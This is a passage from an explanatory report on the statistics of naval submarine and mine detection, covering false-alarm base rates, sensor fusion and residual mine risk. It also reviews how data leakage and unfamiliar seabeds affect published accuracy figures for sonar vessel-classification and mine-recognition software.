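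Proving the false alarm rate takes far more contacts, but harmless contacts are easier to find. To show a rate below 0.009 per cent with the same confidence, the software has to process about 33,000 harmless contacts without one error. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 53,000. A station that hears 500 ships a day could collect 33,000 contacts in a little over two months, but the calculation assumes that contacts are independent, and repeated passes by the same ferry are not. Testers also have to establish that each contact was harmless. If the software missed a submarine among them, the testers would record the miss as a correct rejection.

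Small samples show little about rare errors. The software for disguised drone boats uses a combined cutoff for any class of vessel with fewer than 50 usable validation encounters. Fifty harmless encounters without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 6 per cent.

### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor can make an alert much more trustworthy. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) uses the probability after the first alert as the base rate for the second. In the submarine example, the first alert raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent. If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports the contact, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability rises to about 45 per cent.

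Requiring both sensors to agree means missing more submarines, since both report only 81 per cent of them. A navy could instead accept an alert from either sensor. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), on finding ships by satellite radar, calculates that ten looks, each with a 37 per cent chance of detection, give a 99 per cent chance of at least one detection. But a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per look also becomes a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one over ten looks.

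The 45 per cent figure assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. If the second sensor makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 0.9 per cent even when both agree. Partial overlap can be enough to remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. If it wrongly reports one in ten of the harmless contacts that the first wrongly reported, instead of one in 100, about 7.5 per cent of the joint alerts are true.

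Sensors in the same water can share errors for several reasons. Wylie and Mackie (1972), in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, a study for the US Navy, found that random noise causes few false contacts compared with real objects that return persistent echoes. A second sonar will usually detect the same wreck as the first. *Environmental Information Improves Robotic Search Performance* (2016) models undersea searches in which the local environment affects both missed objects and false alarms, so two vehicles crossing the same difficult patch are both likely to perform badly. Two hydrophones in the surface layer can both miss a submarine in the shadow zone below. Sensors can also share errors because they use the same software, such as the joint algorithm planned for British, American and Australian patrol aircraft.

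The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, shows how badly shared failures can affect a search. Two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) put each beacon's chance of surviving the crash at 80 per cent, and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90 per cent. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 72 per cent. The analysts settled on 77 per cent. The wreck was later found in water the ships had thoroughly covered, and both beacons had apparently failed.

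A second sensor that works differently is therefore more useful than another copy of the first. Mine hunters already combine different sensors when they follow sonar with a camera. Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors (2021), in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*, simulated this process for small squares of seabed, each with a 0.003 per cent chance of containing a mine. A sonar alert raised that chance to 21 per cent, and identification by camera raised it to 93 per cent. The sonar's assumed false alarm rate was 0.01 per cent per square, close to what the submarine example requires. At that rate, the sonar would still report about 50 harmless objects in a minefield 2 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide, which has 500,000 squares. These results depend on assumed error rates, and on the assumption that the camera and the sonar make independent errors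 about the same object.

### Mines left after a search

For mines, the main worry is what the search missed. Suppose planners expect 10 mines in a channel and the search finds 95 per cent of them. On average, half a mine remains. If the number of mines follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that at least one remains is:

residual risk = 1 − e^(−expected mines × share missed) = 1 − e^(−10 × 0.05) ≈ 39%

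If the search really finds only 80 per cent, an average of two mines remain and the residual risk is about 86 per cent. An error of this size is plausible. Stone and colleagues write that detection estimates from manufacturers' specifications and from operators tend to be optimistic, so they capped their own at 90 per cent. Anyone who declares a strait clear, as in the 2026 dispute over Hormuz, needs a measured figure for the share of mines missed.

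The Poisson assumption suits mines laid independently of one another, with a known average number. The formula also assumes that the search has the same, independent chance of finding each mine. Lecture notes from Binghamton University derive the result for a Geiger counter that misses some particles. It follows that the expected number of mines missed does not depend on the number found, so the residual risk in the example stays at 39 per cent whether the search finds no mines or 20.

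That is hard to believe, since finding 20 mines suggests that the enemy laid more than the planners expected. *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, by Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy mine-warfare centre, proposes a negative binomial distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the average. Suppose the planners still expect 10 mines but are very unsure, with a standard deviation of about 10. If a search finds 95 per cent of mines on average, the residual risk is about 5 per cent after finding none and 62 per cent after finding 20. The paper also criticises traditional methods that treat every number of mines as equally likely, which in practice give the same results as expecting about a quadrillion mines.

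The share of mines found is usually an average over the whole area, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it can hide wide local variation. Suppose the search finds 99 per cent of mines on the sandy nine-tenths of a channel and 59 per cent on the rocky tenth. The average is still 95 per cent, but more than 80 per cent of the remaining mines are among the rocks. A second search with the same sonar may miss the same mines.

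A mine left after a search may not damage the next ship. *Evaluation of mine threat* (Redmayne, 1996), written for NATO, gives the basic calculation for a ship in a mined channel. If a mine can damage a ship within a strip 100 metres wide, and it could be anywhere across a channel 1,000 metres wide, the first ship has a 10 per cent chance of damage from that mine. In the example with 10 expected mines, the first ship's risk is therefore about 5 per cent after a 95 per cent search and 18 per cent after an 80 per cent search. Some mines let a set number of ships pass before they explode, so a few safe passages don't prove that a channel is clear.

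### Where to set the threshold

Engineers show the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms by plotting detection probability against false alarm rate at each threshold, and they often summarise the curve in one score. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026), on finding landmines from the air, notes that this score can stay high even when false alarms rank ahead of real mines. The paper recommends counting how much harmless ground people must inspect before they reach each mine.

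The right point on the curve depends on how serious each kind of error is. Responding makes sense when the probability of a real target, multiplied by the loss from missing it, exceeds the probability of a false alarm, multiplied by the loss from responding to one. If missing a submarine is 99 times as bad as a wasted search, a search is worthwhile once the probability of a submarine passes 1 per cent. By that standard, the alerts in the original example come close to justifying an aircraft with sonobuoys. They fall far short of justifying a torpedo in peacetime, when a mistake might start a war. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) proposes weighing losses in a similar way for intelligence warnings, with analysts revising the probability after each new signal.

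Navies already use graded labels to show how sure they are that a contact is a submarine. In *Yes or No*, Phillips, a retired US Navy officer, lists the American ones: NONSUB, POSSUB (possible submarine), PROBSUB (probable submarine) and CERTSUB (certain submarine). He argues that a fleet can tolerate missed submarines far from its carriers, where it will get another chance, but must accept many false alarms close to them. He writes that in the Falklands War the British could not risk missing a submarine, so they fired all 200 of their torpedoes without hitting one. But false alarms can also be dangerous in war, because escorts that rush towards a false contact may leave a gap for the real submarine.

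Wylie and Mackie asked 218 American destroyer officers and sonar operators how sure they would need to be before reporting a contact in 17 situations. They wanted the least certainty in war, more when looking for suspected Soviet submarines, still more in exercises, and the most on routine peacetime voyages. They agreed far less about the harm done by false contacts. About 55 per cent thought it was greatest in war, 28 per cent thought it was least in war, and the rest showed no pattern. Two commanders with the same software could therefore reasonably want opposite changes to its alert threshold when a war begins.

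Lowering the threshold in a crisis can make each alert less likely to be true, even if submarines become more common. Suppose that in peacetime the software detects 60 per cent of submarines and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other contacts, and one contact in 10,000 is a submarine. It raises about 11 alerts per 10,000 contacts, and 6 per cent of them are true. In a crisis, the navy lowers the threshold to detect 95 per cent of submarines, the false alarm rate rises to 5 per cent, and submarines become ten times as common. The software then raises about 509 alerts per 10,000 contacts, and fewer than 2 per cent are true. Officers used to the peacetime setting would see nearly 50 times as many alerts and might take the increase as evidence of an attack. Wylie and Mackie feared a version of this problem with human operators, whose strict peacetime reporting left officers with little practice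 at handling false contacts.

Their experiment also found a way to reduce false reports with little or no loss of correct ones. Sonar operators watched the same simulated displays in two separate weeks. In the second week, a Navy commander in uniform told them that the data were real and important. For one type of sonar signal, false reports fell by 31 per cent while correct reports rose by 20 per cent. For the other, false reports fell by half while correct reports fell by only 4 per cent. Practice from the first week may explain some of this, but the result suggests that attention can improve detection itself, whereas changing a classifier's threshold only trades correct reports against false ones.

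### What operators can add

Unlike in the original example, a competent navy with enough time would usually not act on a single alert. Its operators know which ships are nearby, whether a foreign submarine has left port and what the water is like that day, and they can send something to look again. Bayes' rule shows how much this extra evidence changes the probability that the alert is correct.

Suppose the operators can match 95 per cent of the harmless contacts to ships on AIS. That leaves about 500 unexplained contacts, one of them the submarine. If the software's error rates are the same for these contacts, it produces 0.9 true alerts and 5 false ones, so about 15 per cent of alerts are true. An aircraft then drops sonobuoys, which have the same error rates as the software but make errors independently of it. If they also indicate a submarine, the probability that the alert is true rises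 to 94 per cent.

Each step relies on new information. If the classifier already uses AIS data, an operator who checks the same data and becomes more confident is counting it twice. An operator who has just seen "submarine" on a screen may also hear one in an ambiguous recording. To avoid this, a second operator can judge the recording before seeing the software's answer, though that takes time and people. Context can also mislead operators if a submarine hides its noise beneath that of a merchant ship, because they would then attribute the submarine's noise to the ship.

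A follow-up search is less conclusive when it finds nothing. In the example, a sonobuoy search that finds no submarine lowers the probability from 15 per cent to just under 2 per cent, which is still about 180 times the base rate. Phillips writes that crews traditionally declared NONSUB only after finding something else that explained the alarm, such as a whale. A navy with hundreds of alerts and a few aircraft would have to close many cases without such an explanation.

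## Laboratory tests of software that recognises vessels by sound

The error rates in those examples were assumptions, because navies rarely publish measured rates for their sonar software. Outsiders have to rely on research that uses public recordings, nearly all of merchant ships. That research has often reported accuracies above 90 per cent, but work from 2025 and 2026 shows that much of this success came from how researchers divided their recordings between training and testing.

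### From a recording to a label

*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical passive-sonar classifier. A hydrophone about 100 metres down measures water pressure 32,000 times a second. The researchers reduce this to 20,000 measurements a second and cut the recording into five-second clips.

Software then cuts each clip into very short slices and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. It uses the results to draw a spectrogram, a picture that shows how loud the sound is at each frequency and moment. Hashemi and colleagues tried a plain spectrogram and one that gives low frequencies more of the picture. The second version did better in every test.

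On a plot of frequency against time, a ship's sound usually appears as thin, steady lines at low frequencies and a hazy band higher up. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025) explains that machinery and propellers make the lines, while water flowing past the hull makes the band, which shifts with the ship's speed. A shaft that turns 120 times a minute produces a tone at 2 hertz (cycles a second), and a four-bladed propeller on that shaft produces one at 8 hertz. Both also produce tones at multiples of those frequencies.

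These lines can identify a particular ship. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) shows recordings of one ship on two passages, both with lines at 17, 34, 42, 50 and 59 hertz. All five are close to multiples of 8.4 hertz, which would fit a single rotating source.

A spectrogram can lose this detail. In the plain version, each slice lasts about a fortieth of a second, too short to separate tones less than about 40 hertz apart, so Tyagi's five lines would blur together. Tyagi applies filters up to a second long directly to the sound, which can separate tones about 1 hertz apart. Kitware's *Advancing Undersea Soundscape Awareness* (2025) adds that spectrograms usually discard phase, the exact timing of the sound waves. Kitware, which built UniqueShip with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is developing models that keep phase information.

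In the last step, a neural network classifies the spectrogram. Hashemi and colleagues took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on labelled spectrograms. During training, software compares the network's answer for each clip with the correct label and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The finished network scores every category, and the one with the highest score becomes the label, for example "tug, 0.83".

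The network's scores add up to 1 for any sound. If its only categories are tug, tanker, cargo ship, passenger ship and background noise, it has to classify a submarine as one of those five, possibly with a high score. In *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*, Pfau, a US Navy submariner, warns that such models are bad at flagging sounds unlike any in their training data, and suggests Bayesian neural networks, which are designed to estimate how uncertain their answers are.

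### Data leakage in the older benchmarks

Researchers measure a network's accuracy by testing it on recordings that they left out of its training. Data leakage is an overlap between the training and test recordings that makes the network look more accurate than it is.

VTUAD, a widely used collection of recordings from the Strait of Georgia near Vancouver, consists of one-second clips that its creators appear to have assigned to training and testing at random. One second of a tanker's passage can therefore be in the training set and the next in the test set. A network can then label the test clip correctly by matching that tanker's hum, or the background noise of the same rainy afternoon, without learning what tankers have in common.

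Hashemi and colleagues divided the recordings again under stricter rules. They kept all clips of a vessel on the same side of the split, using the identity number in its AIS broadcasts, and did the same with all background noise from one day. They then trained the same type of network on both versions of three collections: VTUAD, an older one called DeepShip, and their own. The table gives the results for the better kind of spectrogram.

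| Collection | Vessels | Accuracy with vessels on both sides | Accuracy with each vessel on one side | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, 4 categories | 265 | 71.0% | 58.8% | about 25% |
| VTUAD, 5 categories | 93 | 88.8% | 41.6% | about 20% |
| UniqueShip, 5 categories | 3,175 | 82.6% | 66.5% | 20% |

The fall on VTUAD probably overstates the effect of leakage, because some of it comes from a shortage of tankers. The part that Hashemi and colleagues used has only five, so a network trained under the stricter rules learns the sound of a tanker from about four ships. The UniqueShip result is more reliable, because it is based on thousands of vessels and varied by only about one percentage point across five divisions of the data, compared with seven or eight points for the older collections.

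Leakage can also make the wrong network look best. A network called ViT scored highest on UniqueShip, at 83.7 per cent, when the same vessels appeared in both the training and test data, but it came second to the network in the table when each vessel appeared in only one of them. The gap was small both times, but an engineer who relied on the first result to choose a model for a patrol aircraft would have picked the network that was better at memorising ships.

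The finding casts doubt on earlier record scores. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) reported 96.6 per cent accuracy on VTUAD for a network called CATFISH. It was designed to address a weakness in an earlier network, whose accuracy had fallen from about 94 to 84 per cent when its recordings came from ships at mixed distances. Adding measurements of the water, such as temperature and salinity, to one version of CATFISH raised its accuracy from 91.6 to 96.3 per cent. The measurements may have helped CATFISH allow for the way water distorts sound. But they hardly change from one second to the next, so they may also have helped it match a test clip to a training clip from the same recording. Hashemi and colleagues did not test CATFISH, so nobody knows how well it would have scored in their tests.

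Elsborg and colleagues identified another kind of leakage. DeepShip has no recordings of background noise, so some researchers added noise from elsewhere and reported accuracies above 99 per cent. A network trained on this mix can separate "ship" from "no ship" by recognising which hydrophone made the recording.

The same ferries pass a port every day, so a classifier used there will often meet vessels from its training data. That justifies testing it on familiar ships recorded on new days, but not on neighbouring seconds of a passage used in training. Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues (2025), in *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, came close to such a test by training networks on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and testing them on later ones, though almost 60 per cent of the test clips came from ships that were new to the networks.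 Most of the networks scored between 50 and 63 per cent, whereas some earlier studies of ship types had reported 96 to 98 per cent.

### Why more vessels help more than more hours

UniqueShip contains 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels and 977 hours of background noise, recorded by two hydrophones between 2016 and 2023. It is large enough for Hashemi and colleagues to have tested whether adding vessels or adding hours of sound improves accuracy more. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points when they doubled the number of vessels but kept the sound at five hours per category, and by only about one point when they doubled the hours but kept the same vessels.

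The likely reason is that another hour of recordings of the same ferry mostly repeats data the network already has. A new ferry has a different engine, propeller and hull, so the network can learn which features ferries share. A navy may therefore gain less from a thousand hours of recordings of one submarine than from a few hours of each of several submarines.

Recording more vessels will not be enough, however. At 2.5 points per doubling, going from 66.5 to 90 per cent would take more than nine doublings, or about two million vessels, far more than the world's merchant fleet contains. The trend may not continue that far, but it suggests that large improvements will have to come from better methods or sensors.

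Errors also tend to cluster on particular ships. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second model to predict, without access to the sound, whether the classifier had labelled a clip correctly. Always predicting "correct" would have been right 61.7 per cent of the time. Giving the model the vessel's identity raised this to about 77 per cent, while giving it only the vessel's distance, which never exceeded 2 kilometres in the data, made almost no difference. If the software misidentifies a particular trawler, it will probably do so again on the next clip, so repeated alerts about one ship are not independent.

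Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, published a larger collection, *ONCship*, a month after UniqueShip. It contains 4,521 hours of recordings from six stations on Canada's Pacific coast. American and Chinese researchers are therefore now training networks on public recordings from the same Canadian observatory.

Cao and colleagues put each DeepShip vessel's recordings in either the training data or the test data, not both, and added recordings of other ships from ONCship to the training data. The table shows the change in accuracy on DeepShip for three networks.

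| Network | DeepShip only | With recordings from other hydrophones | With recordings from the same hydrophones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| EAT | 65.6% | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| ResNet50 | 39.5% | 37.6% | 36.4% |

BEATs and EAT, both pretrained on large amounts of everyday sound, improved slightly, and improved more when the extra recordings came from the same hydrophones as the test recordings. ResNet50, an older design for images, got worse. All these changes are small compared with the variation of two to eight points between repeated runs. BEATs also did about ten points better on DeepShip than the network in *UniqueShip*. This comparison is rough because the two teams divided the data differently, but it suggests that pretraining on everyday sound is more useful here than pretraining on photographs.

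On ShipsEar, a small collection of recordings from the Spanish port of Vigo, a version of EAT first trained on everyday sound scored 70 per cent. Adding ship noise from ONCship to that first stage raised the score to 76 per cent, but replacing the everyday sound with ONCship lowered it to 62 per cent.

### Recognising individual vessels

A naval analyst often wants to know whether a contact is a particular ship that the navy has heard before. Cao and colleagues tested software on this task with 50 vessels, using about two hours of recordings of each, taken from voyages at least six hours apart. EAT identified the right vessel for 53 per cent of clips, compared with 2 per cent for guessing, and ranked it in the top five for almost 70 per cent. These are good results for ten-second clips, but every vessel in the test was also in the training data, and the network had no way to indicate that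 a clip matched none of them.

Tyagi tested a network called SKANN on a harder task. SKANN turns each recording into a fingerprint, a list of 512 numbers. To identify a ship, software compares its fingerprint with those on file and ranks them by similarity. A navy could add a new ship to the file without retraining the network, and could treat a contact as unknown if nothing on file was similar enough.

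The main test used 40 ships off Brazil, none of them in the training data. For each of 96 recordings, SKANN ranked 98 others. It put the right ship first for 25 per cent of the recordings and in the top ten for 53 per cent. An automatic version of the traditional method, which matches the lines in the spectrum, put the right ship first for 26 per cent. Combining the two methods raised this to 35 per cent, although with so few ships the improvement might be partly luck.

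Leakage had inflated these results too. The Brazilian collection sometimes listed one passage of a ship as two recordings, so the software could match the weather and the hydrophone as well as the ship. Before Tyagi merged these duplicates, SKANN appeared to be right 41 per cent of the time. The duplicates had added between 16 and 21 percentage points to the scores of the three methods, more than the difference between any two of them. The lower figures are more convincing because Tyagi, who has applied for a patent on parts of SKANN, stood to gain from publishing higher ones.

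Recognising an unknown ship as unknown is harder still. If Tyagi set the similarity threshold so that the two error rates were equal, SKANN would reject about 26 per cent of true matches and accept about 26 per cent of false ones. With nearly 100 recordings on file, a new contact would produce about 25 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches.

SKANN did not work on a different network of hydrophones. Tyagi tested it on recordings from the Strait of Georgia, including seven ships that SKANN had never trained on. It ranked the right ship first in one of 17 attempts, which is not clearly better than chance. The traditional method also failed. Further training on up to 90 other local ships helped SKANN recognise those ships, but not the original seven. Tyagi concludes that the software can draw up a shortlist for an analyst but cannot identify a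 ship on its own.

The likely cause is that too few ships were recorded more than once. Of the 646 ships in SKANN's original training data, 500 had only one recording, and a network cannot learn from one recording which sounds come from the ship and which from the conditions in the water that day. Tyagi also had no suitable recordings of one ship at different speeds, so nobody knows how well SKANN works when a ship slows down and the lines move.

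### New places, seasons and noise

Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, studied a simpler question, whether any ship was near a hydrophone. They used 908,072 recordings from 20 stations along 1,600 kilometres of Canada's Atlantic coast, and measured how often their software scored a recording with a ship nearby higher than one without. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The software was right 66 per cent of the time when the training and test data both included recordings from every station, 61 per cent at stations it had not trained on, and 60 per cent when the researchers trained it on one season and tested it on another.

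These scores are low partly because the researchers counted a ship as near if AIS placed it within 50 kilometres, and many such ships were probably inaudible. They also reduced each 11-minute recording to five numbers and used no deep neural network. The drop in scores from known to new stations is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

The share of recordings with a ship nearby also varied widely between stations, from 0.5 per cent at the quietest to 99.8 per cent at the busiest. If a detector found 90 per cent of ships and raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of recordings without one, nearly all its alerts would be right at the busiest station, but only about 4 per cent at the quietest. A navy that tunes its software in a shipping lane and then moves it to the Arctic could therefore find that a much larger share of alerts are false, even if the software works exactly as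 well as before.

Software often works worse when it is moved to new waters. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes a detector of whale calls that gave many more false alarms when researchers moved it to Puget Sound, near Seattle. Background noise, including tones from ships' propellers, caused most of them. The researchers then retrained the last part of the network on sounds that matched the new site. A navy can do the same where it has local recordings, but it may have none from waters close to a rival's bases. Pfau cites research in which changes in the speed of sound at different depths altered a network's accuracy by up to 20 per cent, though that network identified types of seabed, not vessels.

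Noise is another gap in the tests. UniqueShip leaves out recordings with two or more ships close to the hydrophone, so it cannot be used to measure how well a network picks one ship out of traffic. *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests on marine animal sounds, which it says take little account of the quality of real recordings. The US Navy, describing a project to recognise threats automatically on destroyers, calls the task "especially challenging" in moderate to high interference.

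### Submarines and secret recordings

Public tests provide little direct evidence about submarines. In *UniqueShip*, every ship was within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone and most were noisy merchant vessels. A submarine is designed to be quiet and may be ten times as far away, where spreading alone makes its sound 10 to 100 times weaker. Fewer than 11 of the more than 3,000 labelled hours of sound in ONCship come from vessels whose AIS category is "military". Warships often switch AIS off, and submerged submarines do not broadcast it.

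AIS labels can also be wrong for ordinary ships, because a clip labelled as background may contain a boat that carries no transmitter. Hashemi and colleagues found that stretches of "background" longer than 22 hours were full of ships, and discarded them all.

Secret naval systems probably do better than the public ones. Navies have spent decades recording submarines. They use arrays of hydrophones, which can pick out sound from one direction. In ideal conditions, an array of 100 hydrophones makes a signal 100 times stronger relative to the noise. A navy can also follow a contact for hours instead of judging a five-second clip.

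The naval task may also be easier because a submarine hunter does not need to tell tankers from cargo ships, as long as the software does not call either a submarine. Much of the confusion in UniqueShip is between these two types, which can have similar engines and propellers. Hummel and colleagues suggest that categories based on number of propeller blades, ship size and engine type would suit the sounds better.

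Secrecy also makes this software harder to train. Pfau writes that strict rules limit who can train models on classified recordings, and that a navy may have only a few minutes of sound from a rival's newest ship. Cao and colleagues had two hours of sound per vessel, and their software still got almost half the clips wrong. Philipp Stratmann, who runs the maritime technology company Ocean Power Technologies, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that secret sounds are kept in "different classified buckets", which makes them hard to combine. A rival may also have only a few submarines of a given type. A network trained on many hours of sound from two of them could memorise those two and fail to recognise a third, and a test on random clips would not reveal the mistake.

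Navies can try to fill the gap with artificial data, made by altering real recordings or simulating new ones. Altering the pitch is a common method, but it can be a mistake when the task is to identify an individual ship. Tyagi avoided it because a ship's exact frequencies identify it. Hummel and colleagues used a set of alterations that included pitch to improve some of their networks for recognising types of ship. Pfau wrote that researchers had not yet established which alterations help passive sonar.

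None of these public tests involves an opponent who is trying to deceive the software. A crew can change the sound of its vessel by changing speed or switching off machinery, and navies have long used decoys that imitate submarines. Falsified AIS broadcasts could also mislabel training data from public sources. A network that does well on merchant ships, whose crews have no reason to hide their sound, may do much worse against a crew that is trying to avoid recognition.

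Secret systems are probably better than the public ones at recognising submarines that a navy has recorded often and in many conditions. There is much less reason to think they are better at recognising a new submarine in unfamiliar water. To find out, an independent office would have to withhold from the developers all recordings of some submarines, and all recordings from some places and seasons. It would then run the software on continuous recordings, including busy traffic and attempts at deception, and count both missed submarines and false alarms. Outsiders can conclude little from a figure such as the 95 per cent submarine detection claimed in China unless they know whether the test submarines were also in the training data.

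A navy could publish part of such a test without revealing how any submarine sounds, by running its classifier on the merchant ships in UniqueShip and reporting how many it labelled as submarines. Since a false alarm rate means little without a detection probability, the navy would also have to show an independent examiner, in secret, how many submarines the same settings detect. Even if the classifier raised no false alarms across all 4,218 vessels, the test would show only that the rate was below about 0.07 per cent per vessel. That limit is roughly eight times the rate at which half the alerts in the earlier submarine example would be true.

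## Tests of software that finds mines in sonar images

Mine-recognition software should be easier to judge than software that listens for submarines. A navy can put dummy mines on the seabed and count how many the software finds, but it cannot get a rival's newest submarine for a test. A mine on the seabed also stays still, so a vehicle can look at it again from another side. Researchers published some careful tests of mine-recognition software in 2026, but the US Navy has not finished testing the mine-hunting equipment it already uses.

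### How sonar makes a picture of the seabed

A side-scan sonar, towed behind a boat or fitted to an underwater vehicle, sends pulses out to the side. *Sonar Image Datasets* (Gomes, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes its beam as a fan, tall and narrow in the direction of travel. Each pulse therefore covers a thin strip of seabed. Echoes from nearby arrive before those from farther out, and together they form one line of the image. The sonar then moves forward and sends another pulse to add the next line.

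A sonar beam spreads with distance, so the image gets coarser. A beam a third of a degree wide covers about 30 centimetres of seabed at 50 metres, but almost 90 centimetres at 150 metres, where a mine would fill only a pixel or two. Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this loss by combining the echoes of many pulses, as if one much longer sonar had recorded them. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) presents a collection of more than 10,000 such images from sonars that can separate points 3 to 5 centimetres apart along the track. Synthetic aperture sonar needs an extremely steady vehicle, and Zhang writes that rough seas can ruin an image and that a day's work often yields only a few dozen usable ones.

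A mine on a flat seabed appears as a bright spot, the highlight, with a dark shadow behind it. The highlight is the echo from the near side of the mine, and the shadow is the seabed that the mine screens from the sound. For a sonar at height *H* above the seabed and an object of height *h* at horizontal distance *R*, the geometry gives:

shadow length = *hR* / (*H* − *h*)

A mine half a metre tall casts a shadow about 2.6 metres long when it lies 50 metres from a sonar 10 metres above the seabed. A flat stone 10 centimetres high in the same place casts a shadow about half a metre long. The shadow's outline also gives clues to the object's shape.

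Recognition software often works in two steps. A simple detector picks out patches with unusually strong echoes, and a neural network then scores each patch as a target or as clutter (rocks, debris and other harmless objects). The network never scores a mine whose echo is too weak for the detector, so researchers who test only the network do not count that mine as a miss.

### Large networks on unfamiliar seabeds

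Engineers have mostly used small networks for this task, because a large one can memorise a small set of training images. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) tested whether larger networks would do better, using 500,000 image patches from three sea areas. They trained each network on two areas and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each area was the test area once. This prevents the kind of data leakage that inflated older results for ship sounds.

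Moore and colleagues measured average precision, the share of alerts that are true, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The best of their 14 networks reached 89.5 per cent, while two small networks from earlier research reached 55 and 57 per cent. The largest network scored only 67 per cent, so size alone did not ensure a high score. All 14 scored higher when they were trained first on ordinary photographs. In the two designs tested with other kinds of image, photographs helped more than radar or ultrasound images, even though radar and ultrasound images look more like sonar. The researchers suggest this was because the photograph collection was larger and more varied.

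A navy that used the best of these networks would see a much lower share of true alerts than the researchers did, because they had removed many of the harmless patches. They kept about four for every target, whereas their validation data, used to monitor training, had 159. Their best result is roughly equivalent to finding 92 per cent of targets at a single threshold, with 92 per cent of alerts true. A network with that result wrongly flags about 1.9 per cent of harmless patches. If its error rates stayed the same with 159 harmless patches per target, only about 24 per cent of its alerts would be true.

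The scores are probably also somewhat too high because the researchers chose the training settings that worked best on the same three areas. A simple detector had selected all the patches, so the results also leave out any mine it missed.

### Adapting a model trained on photographs

*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that kept the clutter. The team included researchers from a US Navy laboratory in Panama City, Florida. They split images from 148 survey missions by location, so that the software was tested on places absent from its training data. The test set had 67,083 patches, of which 431 were targets.

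DINOv3, a large network already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the web, scored 0.300 with only a simple classifier added on top. The measure is similar to average precision and runs from 0 to 1. Adapting the network with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additions to it, raised the score to 0.679. Additions equal to 0.26 per cent of the network's size worked as well as larger ones.

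The table compares four of their networks, each with its threshold set to find 85 per cent of the targets. The last column shows how often a network would score a random target above a random harmless patch.

| Network | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true | Target scored above clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, not adapted | 3,555 | 9% | 97.5% |
| ResNet18, a small older design | 841 | 30% | 98.1% |
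| TinyViT, a small newer design | 712 | 34% | 99.1% |
| DINOv3, adapted with LoRA | 643 | 36% | 99.1% |

All four look nearly perfect in the last column, although nine in ten alerts from the first network are false. The adapted network wrongly flags just under 1 per cent of harmless patches, about the same rate as in the earlier submarine example. A much larger share of its alerts are correct than in that example because targets made up one patch in 156 here, compared with one in 10,000 there. Targets may be much rarer in a real channel.

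Two further training steps made no measurable difference to the score. In the first, the researchers gave the network extra training on the 5,000 harmless patches it rated most likely to be targets. A control version trained on 5,000 random patches scored 0.0045 higher, within the margin of error of 0.012. This is probably because the network already separated targets from clutter almost perfectly in the training areas, and the hardest patches there were not the kind it would misclassify elsewhere.

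The second step was contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent all targets similarly to one another and differently from clutter. It changed the score by 0.0002, apparently because the network had already learned most of this in the earlier training. Engineers often assume that both steps help, so these results could save them some work.

The first step reduced the average error in the network's confidence scores from about 1.2 to 0.3 percentage points. But more than 99 per cent of the patches were harmless, and most of those were easy to classify. The average is therefore a poor guide to the error on the few patches that would raise an alert, where a commander has to decide how far to trust the network.

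Zimmerman and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting points, and withdrew several conclusions they had drawn from single runs. Across those three runs, the adapted DINOv3 is not clearly better than TinyViT, which is less than a tenth of its size. Moore and colleagues found that bigger networks did much better, but they report only one score for each network. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, but it may explain some of the smaller differences.

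A navy also could not count on the 85 per cent detection rate in the table. The researchers set each threshold using the correct answers for the test data, which a navy entering a new strait would not have. When they set the thresholds using other missions instead, the networks found between 77 and 93 per cent of the targets. Results also varied with the vehicle that carried the sonar. At one threshold, the adapted network found 83 per cent of targets overall, but 91 per cent from one vehicle and 69 per cent from another. For the same number of mines, the second vehicle's survey would miss more than three times as many as the first's.

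Zimmerman and colleagues compared three network designs in this way, and the same vehicle gave the best results with all three. This suggests that some surveys were harder than others, so a better network might not close the gap. They recommend recalibrating the software for each survey if a navy has to guarantee a minimum detection rate.

### How the seabed changes the results

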